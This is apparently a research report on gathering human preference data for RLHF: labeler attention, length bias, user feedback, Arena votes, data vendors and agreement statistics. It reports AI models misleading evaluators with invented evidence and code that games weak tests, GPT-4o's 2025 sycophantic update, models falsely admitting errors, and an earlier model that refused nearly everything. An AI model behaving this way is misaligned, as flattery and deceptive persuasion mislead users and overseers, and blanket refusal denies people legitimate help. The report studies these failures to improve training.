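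Mouse tracking makes people read unnaturally, so it helps to compare it with eye tracking. In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) recorded the eye movements of 24 people with at least a master's degree. The participants skipped about half the words, in answers that averaged only 58 words. Readers normally skip many short words, so this doesn't prove that they were careless. They spent slightly longer per word on the answers that the dataset's original labelers had rejected, perhaps because those answers were harder to follow.

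Labelers may read very slowly because two answers are hard to compare, so slow reading isn't a reliable sign of good work. In de Langis and colleagues' data, people who disagreed with each other read more slowly than people who agreed (338 milliseconds per word against 315) and went back and forth between the answers more often. However, returning to an answer at least once was associated with higher agreement.

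Poor judgments don't necessarily cancel out either. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed labelers with highly inconsistent answers from existing data. This flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points out of 100. Removing any group of labelers could flip some verdicts by chance, but the researchers found that the inconsistent labelers also leaned in a particular direction.

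### Length and formatting

A labeler who skims can see that an answer is long and neatly organized, but has to read it to find out that it is wrong. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 experiment by Singhal and colleagues in which a reward model learned from people's votes on Stack Exchange answers. The language model trained on the reward model's scores wrote longer answers of lower quality.

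The bias toward longer answers can be large. One of the HelpSteer3 reward models lost about 25 percentage points of accuracy when the wrong answer was longer than the right one. But Bansal, Dang and Grover found no noticeable difference in length between the answers people preferred and the ones they rejected. They had capped Alpaca's answers at 128 tokens, which left little room for padding.

Careless labels can strengthen the correlation between a reward model's scores and answer length. Wu trained small reward models on Anthropic's comparisons after swapping the winner and loser in a random share of them. The correlation was 0.16 with the original labels and 0.39 with half the labels swapped, which left them with no information about quality. Random labels shrink the differences between rewards, but a correlation doesn't depend on the size of those differences, so length can explain more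 of the variation that remains. The usual check of the reward model's accuracy would miss the early stages of this, because swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points.

A small amount of biased data could be enough to teach a model to favor formatting. Suppose a laboratory has 100 comparisons, and only ten pair an answer that has headings with one that doesn't. In nine of those, labelers ignore the headings, and the answer with headings wins half the time on average. In the tenth, a labeler picks the answer with headings because it looks organized. Answers with headings then win an average of 5.5 of the ten comparisons, or 55%. As with the sympathetic opening, a 55% win rate is enough at β = 0.1 to raise a feature's share of answers from 10% to about 45%.

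The biased judgments in this example are only 1% of the dataset, but they are 10% of the comparisons that teach the reward model how to score headings. If all 100 comparisons had differed in headings, the same single judgment would have raised the share from 10% to only about 12%. The safety labels that made OpenAI's model refuse everything were also about 1% of the reward model's data. Before assuming that a few bad labels will be harmless, a laboratory should count how many of its comparisons are between answers that differ in the affected feature.

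The simplest remedy is to show labelers answers of similar length and format, as Juzek and Ward did for length in their study of overused words. Another is to give length its own term in the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(q_A − q_B + c × (length_A − length_B))

The laboratory fits the quality scores q and the coefficient c together, then uses only q as the reward. If labelers choose an answer 55% of the time when it is 100 words longer than an equally good one, c is 0.002 per word. This method may underrate longer answers, because they often do contain more useful information and the length term may capture some of that quality.

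Wang and colleagues' results show why it is also worth correcting for length when testing the model. They used reinforcement learning with their best reward model to train Llama 3.1, and its average answer grew from 1,729 to 2,200 characters. Its win rate on a version of the AlpacaEval test that adjusts for length still rose from 38.1% to 57.6%, so the improvement didn't come only from longer answers, at least as judged by GPT-4 Turbo. DPO on the same comparisons shortened the answers to about 1,500 characters, so the training method can affect length as much as the labelers' preferences do.

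### Confidence and persuasion

Wen and colleagues cite Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) for evidence that assertive wording can also lead people to approve flawed answers. Conversely, OpenAI's researchers suspected that InstructGPT hedged too much because they had told labelers to reward humility. Telling labelers to prefer confident or modest answers changes the tone, but it doesn't help them find out which answer is right.

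Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes models better at persuading people than at being correct. In one task, a model answered a question about a long story and argued for its answer. Evaluators could read the story and had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to read it, run it and write their own tests. The researchers trained two question-answering models, one using a reward model for general chatbot preferences and the other using one specific to this task. For programming, they based the reward on whether the program passed two simple tests, to imitate how people check code.

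Approval rose after training, while correctness barely changed.

| | Questions, general reward | Questions, task-specific reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in approval | 9.4 points | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that evaluators accepted | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The trained models gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. One evaluator accepted a made-up passage because its "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The trained models' programs were harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test the evaluators wrote. Evaluators used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer than before on the programs, so they hadn't become lazier.

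*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, raises a serious objection to this experiment. Their examination of the code found that the reward models never received the story, and that the model being trained received so little of it that about 86 to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. Neither could learn to favor the truth, so training could only improve persuasion.

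When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full story, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training with the general reward. When they used the newer model but cut the story short again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it did not fall as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the human evaluation or retrain the programming model, for which cut-off text was a less severe problem.

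The evaluators' mistakes in the original study were real, but the study is now poor evidence about how often ordinary RLHF produces them. Its 7-billion-parameter models are also small and old. The result still shows what happens when a reward depends on a judge who cannot check an answer, as can be the case with a hurried labeler.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern in other tasks. RLHF increased the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating by 48%, to more than 80%. In a marketplace test, the trained model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements.

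### Checking correctness, and the time it takes

As a remedy, Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness directly. Models trained this way became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled evaluators far less often. This method requires an answer key or a thorough set of tests, which the researchers had for both tasks. A laboratory without either can ask labelers to check the facts before choosing the answer they prefer, but none of these studies measured whether that reduces the effect of confident wording.

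More time should help, because three minutes was too little to read stories that averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take an ordinary reader around 15 minutes. Readers without a time limit had agreed on the answer key for the same questions, yet evaluators with three minutes were wrong more than 40% of the time even before RLHF. The comparison isn't exact, because the evaluators also had to contend with a model's arguments for its answer, and none of these studies varied only the time limit.

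Tools help only if people use them to check the right things. Wen and colleagues let programmers run any test they liked, but in a pilot study the programmers wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. NVIDIA let labelers for HelpSteer3 search the web, which could expose an invented statistic, but Wang and colleagues reported no comparison with labelers who couldn't search.

A laboratory could measure the benefit by giving labelers some pairs of answers with known errors and counting how many errors they miss as their time and tools vary. It could then compare the benefit with the extra cost. At $15 an hour, a three-minute judgment costs 75 cents, and one that allows 15 minutes to read the story costs $3.75.

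## Using feedback from a product's users

A chatbot's users already read its answers, and some will rate them for free by clicking a button. A company can use these ratings to test a new model, or train on them as it would on paid labels.

Users judge answers to their own requests, so they know what they wanted. But they have no labeling instructions, so one user may give a thumbs-up because an answer is correct and another because it is funny. They also rarely check facts, and many asked because they didn't know the answer.

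Users also choose whether to respond, which can bias the results even if every click is sincere. Suppose 1,000 people get a frank answer about their business plan and 1,000 get a flattering one, and 700 in each group are satisfied. Satisfied users click thumbs up 2% of the time after the frank answer and 4% after the flattering one, because praise puts them in a good mood. Dissatisfied users click thumbs down 3% of the time in both groups. The frank answer gets 14 thumbs up and 9 down, or 61% approval, and the flattering one gets 28 up and 9 down, or 76%. A reward model trained on these clicks would score flattery higher, even though both answers satisfied the same number of people.

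### Thumbs, choices and return visits

A thumbs up or down rates a single answer without comparing it to another. A company can train a reward model to predict these ratings. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes doing this with "love reactions" from a live product. The reward model estimates the chance that an answer will receive one, and training combines that estimate with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. Every answer without a reaction counts as a negative example, even if the user found it useful.

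Asking users to choose between two answers side by side is closer to a paid preference comparison than asking them to rate each answer separately. A generous user can't rate both answers highly, but the choice may depend on things other than the text. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a ranking that is based on choices people make during ordinary chats and adjusted for loading time, length and formatting.

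Continued use is the least direct signal. Companies measure it in A/B tests, which give a new version to a small share of users and compare their behavior with everyone else's. Continued use covers people who never click a feedback button, but it doesn't show which answer brought them back or whether coming back was good for them.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

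OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Its longer account of May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback probably amplified the shift.

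Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers thought it "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but its release process didn't include a test for it. It released the model because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was the wrong decision.

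The New York Times later interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. According to the excerpt in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns, but OpenAI overruled them when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back. The Decoder, a technology news site, draws on the same reporting and adds that daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of success. The warnings sound stronger in this reporting than in OpenAI's account.

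OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block releases over behavior problems even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and long-term satisfaction, and to let some users try new versions early.

### What the episode shows about cause

The episode is strong evidence that users can approve of a model that its developer considers harmful. OpenAI withdrew the model despite good user metrics, which hurt the company's reputation somewhat.

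The evidence that the thumbs data caused the problem is much weaker. OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment" and does not report retraining the model without the new signal. Memory may also have contributed. OpenAI had seen it make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, later tested 14 models and found that putting a profile of the user directly before a question increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points.

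Still, simple arithmetic shows how a new signal could have this effect without being very strong. Suppose the primary reward scores a flattering answer 0.2 lower than a frank one, while the thumbs signal scores it 0.3 higher. If the thumbs signal has 10% of the weight, the combined gap is

0.9 × (−0.2) + 0.1 × 0.3 = −0.15

When the thumbs signal has 50% of the weight, the gap is +0.05. With β = 0.1, a kind of flattery that starts in 10% of answers falls to about 2% in the first case and rises to about 15% in the second. Training starts to increase this flattery once the thumbs signal has more than 40% of the weight. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI has not published its weights, but they show how several changes that each look harmless alone could together increase flattery.

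### Do people prefer answers that agree with them?

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested whether human judgments encourage sycophancy. GPT-4 described 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data using 23 features, such as whether an answer was truthful or matched the user's beliefs. A formula fitted to those features then predicted which answers the crowd workers preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, but no feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthfulness also made an answer more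 likely to be preferred.

In a second test, each user stated one of 266 misconceptions. Claude 2's reward model scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the agreeing answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers also tended to prefer the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The test was severe because the researchers had used another Anthropic reward model to pick each agreeing answer from 4,096 attempts.

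Optimizing against Claude 2's reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Two kinds, biased feedback on users' work and repetition of their mistakes, increased during reinforcement learning. But when the researchers used the reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, repetition of mistakes decreased. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning, so the preference data can't be the only source. Shapira and colleagues later tested public reward models and also found that they scored agreement higher on some prompts and correction higher on others.

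A model should agree with a user who is right, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model judge whether each user's claim was valid, as well as how far each answer agreed with it. They did this for Anthropic's data, for Zhang and colleagues' Community Alignment, and for votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where anyone can enter a prompt and choose between two anonymous models' answers. The table shows how often the preferred answer agreed more with the claim than the other answer did, minus how often it agreed less, in percentage points.

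| User's claim | Anthropic | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is modest, and much of it occurs where agreement is appropriate. The worrying result is that Arena users who made an invalid moral claim preferred agreement by 23.4 points. The preference on Arena also grew with the stakes, from 7.8 points for trivial claims to 16.3 for serious ones, while in Anthropic's data it shrank from 12.5 to 2.9.

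### Judging an answer to one's own question

Suppose a user writes, "I missed my sister's wedding for a concert and she's furious. She's overreacting, right?" One answer agrees, and the other suggests an apology. A labeler who has never met either sibling can weigh the two answers calmly. The user already believes their sister is overreacting, so the agreeing answer seems correct to them as well as kind. The other answer asks them to admit a fault and do something unpleasant. They may be grateful for it in a month, but the product collects their rating right after they read it.

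*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) summarizes experiments that fit this explanation. Participants rated sycophantic answers higher in quality. They also trusted sycophantic models more, considered them less biased and were more willing to use them again.

The differences in the table also fit this idea. Arena's voters are often asking for themselves, whereas Anthropic's crowd workers were acting as users and had less at stake. But the datasets also differ in their topics, models and instructions, so we can't attribute the gap to who asked the question. Sharma and colleagues' misconception test doesn't settle the question either, because the crowd workers were not the people who held the misconceptions. A direct test would show the same pairs of answers to the person who asked and to a stranger.

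### Public votes on Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks models by applying the Bradley-Terry formula to its votes, with one score for each model instead of each answer. Beating a strong model therefore counts for more than beating a weak one. On Arena's scale, a model that leads another by 100 points wins about 64% of the votes between them.

Voters also reward presentation. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang describe a correction called style control, which adds terms for length, headings, bold text and lists to the ranking formula. The length term uses the difference between two answers' lengths divided by their total, so a 20-token gap counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. Length had by far the largest effect of these features. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini fell below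 most leading models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. As with reward models, correcting for length may also remove some real quality.

Arena later added terms for emojis and tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them for fun.

Meta's release of Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 shows how a developer can use these tastes. Meta advertised an Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version", according to Willison. That version ranked second, or fifth with style control, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Its answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emojis. Arena complained that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customized for human preference. The standard version ranked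 32nd, although the gaps between neighboring models were often small.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in a podcast interview quoted by Willison (2025) that tuning a version to reach the top had been "relatively easy", and that the released model wasn't tuned this way. Meta has not explained what data it used for the tuning, so we don't know whether the data included votes.

### A dispute over private testing

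Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta privately tested 27 model variants on Arena before releasing Llama 4. They argue that testing many variants and publishing only the best score makes a company's model look better than it is, because the highest of several noisy scores is partly luck. When they submitted two identical copies of a model, the copies scored 1052 and 1069. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticize.

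Arena replied that the margins of error on those two scores overlap, and that any developer may test variants privately. It estimates that luck adds about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, and says this gain disappears as new votes arrive. Singh and colleagues found much larger gains in a simulation, but Arena objects that they chose the simulation's variance arbitrarily. Arena also promised to mark some scores as provisional until a model has collected 2,000 new votes after release.

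Arena seems right that new votes remove the luck, but they don't remove a real difference in charm. If one of 27 variants is more cheerful and voters like cheerfulness, its lead will last. New votes for an experimental version also can't correct people's impression of a different model that the company releases.

### Training toward the votes

If very positive answers differed from other answers only in tone, their 64% win rate would be enough to raise their share from 10% to 97% at β = 0.1. But a voter who likes some warmth in one answer doesn't necessarily want it in nearly all of them.

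Singh and colleagues tested how much training on Arena data improves a model. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model three times with the same training budget, varying the share of examples that came from Arena. They compared each version with Llama 3.1 8B on Arena Hard and measured general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice test.

| Share of Arena data | Arena Hard win rate | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
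| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The model's win rate on Arena Hard more than doubled, while its score on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge fell slightly. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign of overfitting, meaning that the model improved on Arena's kind of prompt but not in general. Arena answers that Arena Hard uses an AI judge rather than human votes, so the result doesn't prove that a model would climb the public ranking. One multiple-choice test is also a narrow measure of general ability. Because the experiment used supervised fine-tuning, it is stronger evidence for the value of Arena's prompts and answers than for the danger of optimizing for votes.

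### The case for using user feedback

The same experiment can be read more favorably, since a model that improves on requests people really make has improved at something useful. Users bring problems that laboratories might not think to commission, and they bring them in many languages. The share of Arena prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Arena's visitors are still an unusual group that includes many developers, and a sample of 33,000 conversations had dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. A company avoids this problem by collecting feedback from its own users, although those who click to give feedback may differ from those who don't.

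The scale of user feedback is also hard to match. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the rollback. If one in a thousand of them gave feedback once a week, OpenAI would collect 500,000 judgments a week, and within three weeks it would have more than Meta bought for Llama 2.

A company can get much of this benefit without rewarding the model for clicks. OpenAI observes that a thumbs down usually means something went wrong. With users' permission, a company could send those conversations to labelers, who would identify the fault and judge new answers under the company's instructions. The labelers would have time to check the facts, and they would decide what to reward. This would miss flattery that users enjoyed, so the labelers should also see some answers that got a thumbs up.

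### Finding the attentive users

Some users click carefully and others click anything to get rid of the question. A data vendor can catch careless labelers with test items that have known answers, but a company can't choose what its users ask. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose drawing the two answers from different models, one stronger than the other. An attentive user should then pick the stronger model's answer more often than a careless one does:

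P(user picks the stronger model) = ½ + η × (μ − ½)

Here μ is how often a fully attentive person would pick the stronger model, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full attention. If μ is 0.74, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model about 37 times in 50, and a user with η = 0.2 picks it about 27 times. These counts typically vary by 3 or 4 by chance, so 50 choices are usually enough to tell the two users apart, but five would not be.

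The company doesn't know in advance how attentive each user is (η). Cai and Li's algorithm starts with a guess about how η varies across users, estimates each user's η from their choices, uses those estimates to improve the guess, and repeats until the estimates barely change. The company then excludes the users who seem least attentive.

They tested this with 400 simulated users who made 50 choices each. A reward model supplied the attentive choices, and the rest were random. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B with DPO on all the choices, and another on only the choices of the 80% of users who seemed most attentive. The table shows how often each trained model beat the original.

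| Source of prompts | Users' attentiveness | All users | Top 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Mostly high, some very low | 63% | 67% |
| UltraFeedback | Spread out | 58% | 64% |
| HelpSteer3 | Mostly high, some very low | 67% | 73% |
| HelpSteer3 | Spread out | 67% | 68% |

Filtering left less data but helped in every case except when both answers came from the same model. It made no difference then, because μ is 0.5 and careful users look the same as careless ones. A company using this method therefore has to show some users answers from a model it knows is worse.

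Real users also vary more than the simulated ones. The main experiments assume that μ is the same for everyone, so a careful user may look careless if they have unusual tastes or ask questions that both models answer well. The method measures attention rather than judgment, so if the stronger model is also more flattering, an attentive user who always picks the flattering answer will look like one of the company's best judges.

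## Contracting with data vendors and checking their work

A company can choose and test paid labelers before they start work, which it can't do with users who give feedback. But it usually reaches labelers through a data vendor, so it may never meet the people whose judgments it buys.

### The market in late 2026

Much of the data vendors' business is now finding people with professional skills. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 among the platforms that recruit programmers, lawyers, investment bankers and journalists. Some of these workers have lost their jobs, some have advanced degrees but can't find a job, and others also work full-time elsewhere. Pay can reach $150 an hour or more, ten times what Chakrabarty and colleagues paid their general readers. By mid-2025, a single piece of labeling could cost a laboratory as much as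 $100, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal, sources say* (2025).

Mercor has grown especially fast. Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, reports that Mercor's customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and that investors valued it at $10 billion in October 2025. In November 2026 it raised $750 million at a $20 billion valuation. Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), announced the round in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* and put the company's network at more than five million experts.

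According to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), Mercor pays more than $4 million a day to 30,000 contractors, who make up less than 1% of its network. That averages about $133 per person per day. Someone paid $150 an hour would earn that in under an hour, so most of these contractors must work short hours, earn much less than the top rate, or both.

Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build AI models, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting on the company's finances. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, so when a laboratory pays $100 for a rubric, the people who wrote and reviewed it share about $67 on average.

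Mercor has opened offices in New York and London and bought Deeptune, which builds copies of business software for AI agents to practice in. It also plans an office in Asia and hopes to sell to Chinese developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. There it will compete with a Chinese rival to Surge that investors have valued at $1 billion on only $30 million in orders (The Information, *Why China’s Answer to Surge AI Got a $1 Billion Valuation*). In the US, Snorkel AI raised $350 million at a valuation of $3.5 billion in September 2026 (Deutscher, 2026, *Training data provider Snorkel AI raises $350M at $3.5B valuation*). These sums show how much data investors expect laboratories to buy, but they are a poor guide to its quality.

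### When a competitor buys into the vendor

Laboratories often give data vendors prototypes and private data, and the tasks they order reveal what their models can't yet do. This became a problem in June 2025, when Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. The shares carry no votes, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025), but Scale's other customers worried that Meta would learn their plans.

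Google had spent about $150 million with Scale in 2024, or 17% of Scale's revenue, and had planned to spend about $200 million in 2025. Within days, Google decided to leave, and Reuters reported that Microsoft and xAI were pulling back too. The head of Handshake said demand had "tripled overnight", but Handshake competes with Scale and has an incentive to make that claim.

Meta's stake in Scale was only one cause. Google had been looking for other vendors for more than a year. OpenAI's finance chief said the company would keep working with Scale, but a few days later a spokesperson confirmed it was phasing Scale out. According to *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* (Metz, 2025), OpenAI had started to wind down the work before the deal because it needed more specialized data than Scale could provide.

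Scale has since turned toward selling AI applications to businesses. *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO* (Dina, 2026) reported in July 2026 that the company expects this business to overtake its data business within 18 months. In early December, Scale cut dozens of jobs from the team that serves leading AI laboratories. *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (Faisal, 2026) still lists OpenAI and Google among the laboratories the team works with, so their break with Scale may not have been complete.

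Vendors can also lose customers over security failures. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a cyberattack in March 2026 and had not resumed it by July, according to 茄子.

Laboratories can avoid some of this by employing labelers directly. Foody told Reuters that many wanted to, although Mercor also sells the recruiting technology they would need. Meta drafted its own engineers to label data. *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026) reports that by June 2026 their unit of 6,500 people was in open revolt, and that Meta's chief technology officer had called the reorganization "atrocious". Engineers can keep the work confidential and know what the model is for, but they are expensive, and people who resent a task may not do it carefully.

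### A six-week purchase

Lambert describes how a contract for preference comparisons tends to go, using a smaller contract of about $500,000 over six weeks as an example. This is one practitioner's general account of what can happen, not a record of a particular purchase.

Good labelers are scarce, and vendors give priority to customers with big budgets or names that will impress other customers. New buyers without a reputation may have to wait. Vendors often discount the first batches to win a customer. The standard terms often forbid releasing the data publicly, so the contract is worth reading closely.

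The laboratory and the vendor then agree on the instructions, and labels start to arrive in weekly batches. In the first weeks, the laboratory reads the labels, finds where labelers misunderstood the task, and has the vendor correct the misunderstandings. It expects to throw away more of these batches than of later ones.

If a vendor delivers equal amounts each week under a six-week, $500,000 contract, a week's labels cost about $83,000. If the laboratory discards half of the first two weeks' work, it loses a sixth of the data, and each label it keeps costs 20% more than the contract price. The number of labels the contract buys depends on the task. At $100 each, $500,000 buys 5,000 labels. At the $7.50 that Chakrabarty and colleagues paid writers for a comparison, it would buy about 67,000 before the vendor's share.

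The laboratory hopes to see the data improve its model by the fourth or fifth week. The training pipeline therefore has to be ready before the first batch arrives, because otherwise the team can't tell the vendor what to change until it is too late. If the model is late, the laboratory can't easily postpone the labeling, because the vendor has assigned its people weeks ahead. Lambert describes inexperienced teams reaching the last weeks with no clear improvement and having to keep collecting judgments on answers from a model they don't trust. Those labels may be useless for the next model. Buying demonstrations is less rushed, because they don't have to match the current model's answers.

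Lambert reports that data companies have repeatedly failed to deliver what they promised until the customer threatened legal or financial action, and that some have advertised customers they never worked with. Lambert thinks that even when everyone behaves well, millions of dollars' worth of this data probably never ends up in a finished model.

A buyer could reduce these risks by writing an acceptance test into the contract, such as a minimum score on hidden test questions. The buyer could also require an anonymous labeler ID on each label, so that it can trace bad work to individual labelers.

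### How much the vendor matters

The *Llama 2* team reported that different platforms and vendors can lead to "markedly different down-stream model performance", and concluded that laboratories should check even the data that vendors supply. Laboratories rarely say this much about their suppliers, and Meta had no obvious reason to exaggerate.

But the team gave no scores, named no vendors, and didn't say whether the vendors had the same prompts, instructions or budget. The team was also discussing demonstrations, where a vendor's writers determine every word the model imitates, so the difference may be smaller for comparisons. Two vendors' labels also differ in NVIDIA's HelpSteer3, but this is no clearer evidence because the vendors had different prompts.

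During the calibration period, a laboratory can, at little cost, give two vendors the same few hundred items and the same instructions, then compare their labels with each other and with its own. This can reveal a habit, such as always giving strong verdicts, before the laboratory has paid for 60,000 labels, though it won't show how the finished models would differ.

### What an agreement rate means

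Vendors and researchers often report how frequently two labelers agree. Suppose two people check the same answers, each accepts 70% of them, and they give the same verdict on 80%. Much of that agreement could be luck. If each had accepted 70% at random, both would accept an answer 49% of the time and both would reject it 9% of the time, for a total of 58%. Cohen's kappa, the version for two labelers, corrects for this:

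κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52

The same 80% can mean something quite different if the labelers accept more or less of what they see:

| Share each labeler accepts | Chance agreement | Kappa when they agree on 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.60 |
| 70% | 58% | 0.52 |
| 90% | 82% | −0.11 |

In the last row, each labeler rejects 10% of the answers, but the two never reject the same answer. They still agree on 80% of the answers, which would satisfy a contract that requires only 80% agreement.

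### Random errors and shared errors

Random errors make a reward model's preferences weaker. Suppose careful labelers would choose answer A over B 90% of the time, but a quarter of the labels then get flipped at random. A's share becomes

0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70

and the reward gap falls from ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 to ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. With β = 1, training on the clean labels would raise a feature from 10% of answers to 50%, while training on the noisy ones would raise it to only 21%.

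Labelers can produce this much noise without making deliberate mistakes. A guess is wrong half the time, so if labelers guess on half of the items, a quarter of the labels will be flipped.

As long as random errors flip fewer than half of the labels, the response that most labelers prefer still wins, so a laboratory can make up for these errors with more data. If labelers guess on half of the items, a 60% preference shrinks to 55%, and the laboratory needs about four times as many labels to detect it because the margin over 50% has halved. A vendor that charges half as much per label but lets its labelers guess this often would therefore cost twice as much for the same information about close calls.

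If the laboratory knows the share of flipped labels, f, it can also correct for it. When A wins a share q of the recorded labels, careful labelers would have chosen it

(q − f) / (1 − 2f)

of the time, which gives (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.50 = 0.90 in this example.

None of this works for errors that labelers share. Compare two teams that each get 75% of items right:

| | Independent errors | Same errors |
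|---|---|---|
| How often two labelers agree | 62.5% | 100% |
| Accuracy of one labeler | 75% | 75% |
| Accuracy of a majority of three | 84% | 75% |

The people on the second team might all overlook the false claim about ibuprofen and food. A laboratory that judged teams by agreement alone would choose this one, and the reward model would learn the wrong preference on a quarter of the items with full confidence. Finding these errors requires comparing the labels with answers from outside the team.

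### How noisy is Anthropic's public data?

*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites several papers that found that more than 20% of the labels in many preference datasets are noisy. Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons are a natural place to check for this noise, because they are public and many researchers train on them.

The two rechecks described earlier give a rough estimate. Agreement with the original labels was about 63% for Bai and colleagues, on a sample they thought unusually hard, and 59% for de Langis and colleagues. If every pair has one right answer, both people find it with the same probability a, and their errors are independent, then they agree

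a² + (1 − a)²

of the time. Solving for a gives an accuracy of about 75% from the first figure and 71% from the second, which means that roughly 25 to 29% of the labels are wrong.

That is in line with the papers' estimates, but it could be too high or too low. Two careful people may prefer different answers when both are helpful and differ only in style, and the formula counts that as an error. If both people are misled by the same confidently stated mistake, the formula counts their agreement as a success. The figures are therefore good evidence that people often disagree about these comparisons, and weaker evidence that a quarter of the labels are mistakes.

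### Hidden test questions

A laboratory or vendor can measure carelessness directly by mixing in questions whose answers it already knows, often called golden questions. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that almost every careful person should give the same answer to these questions, and that the questions should look like the rest of the work.

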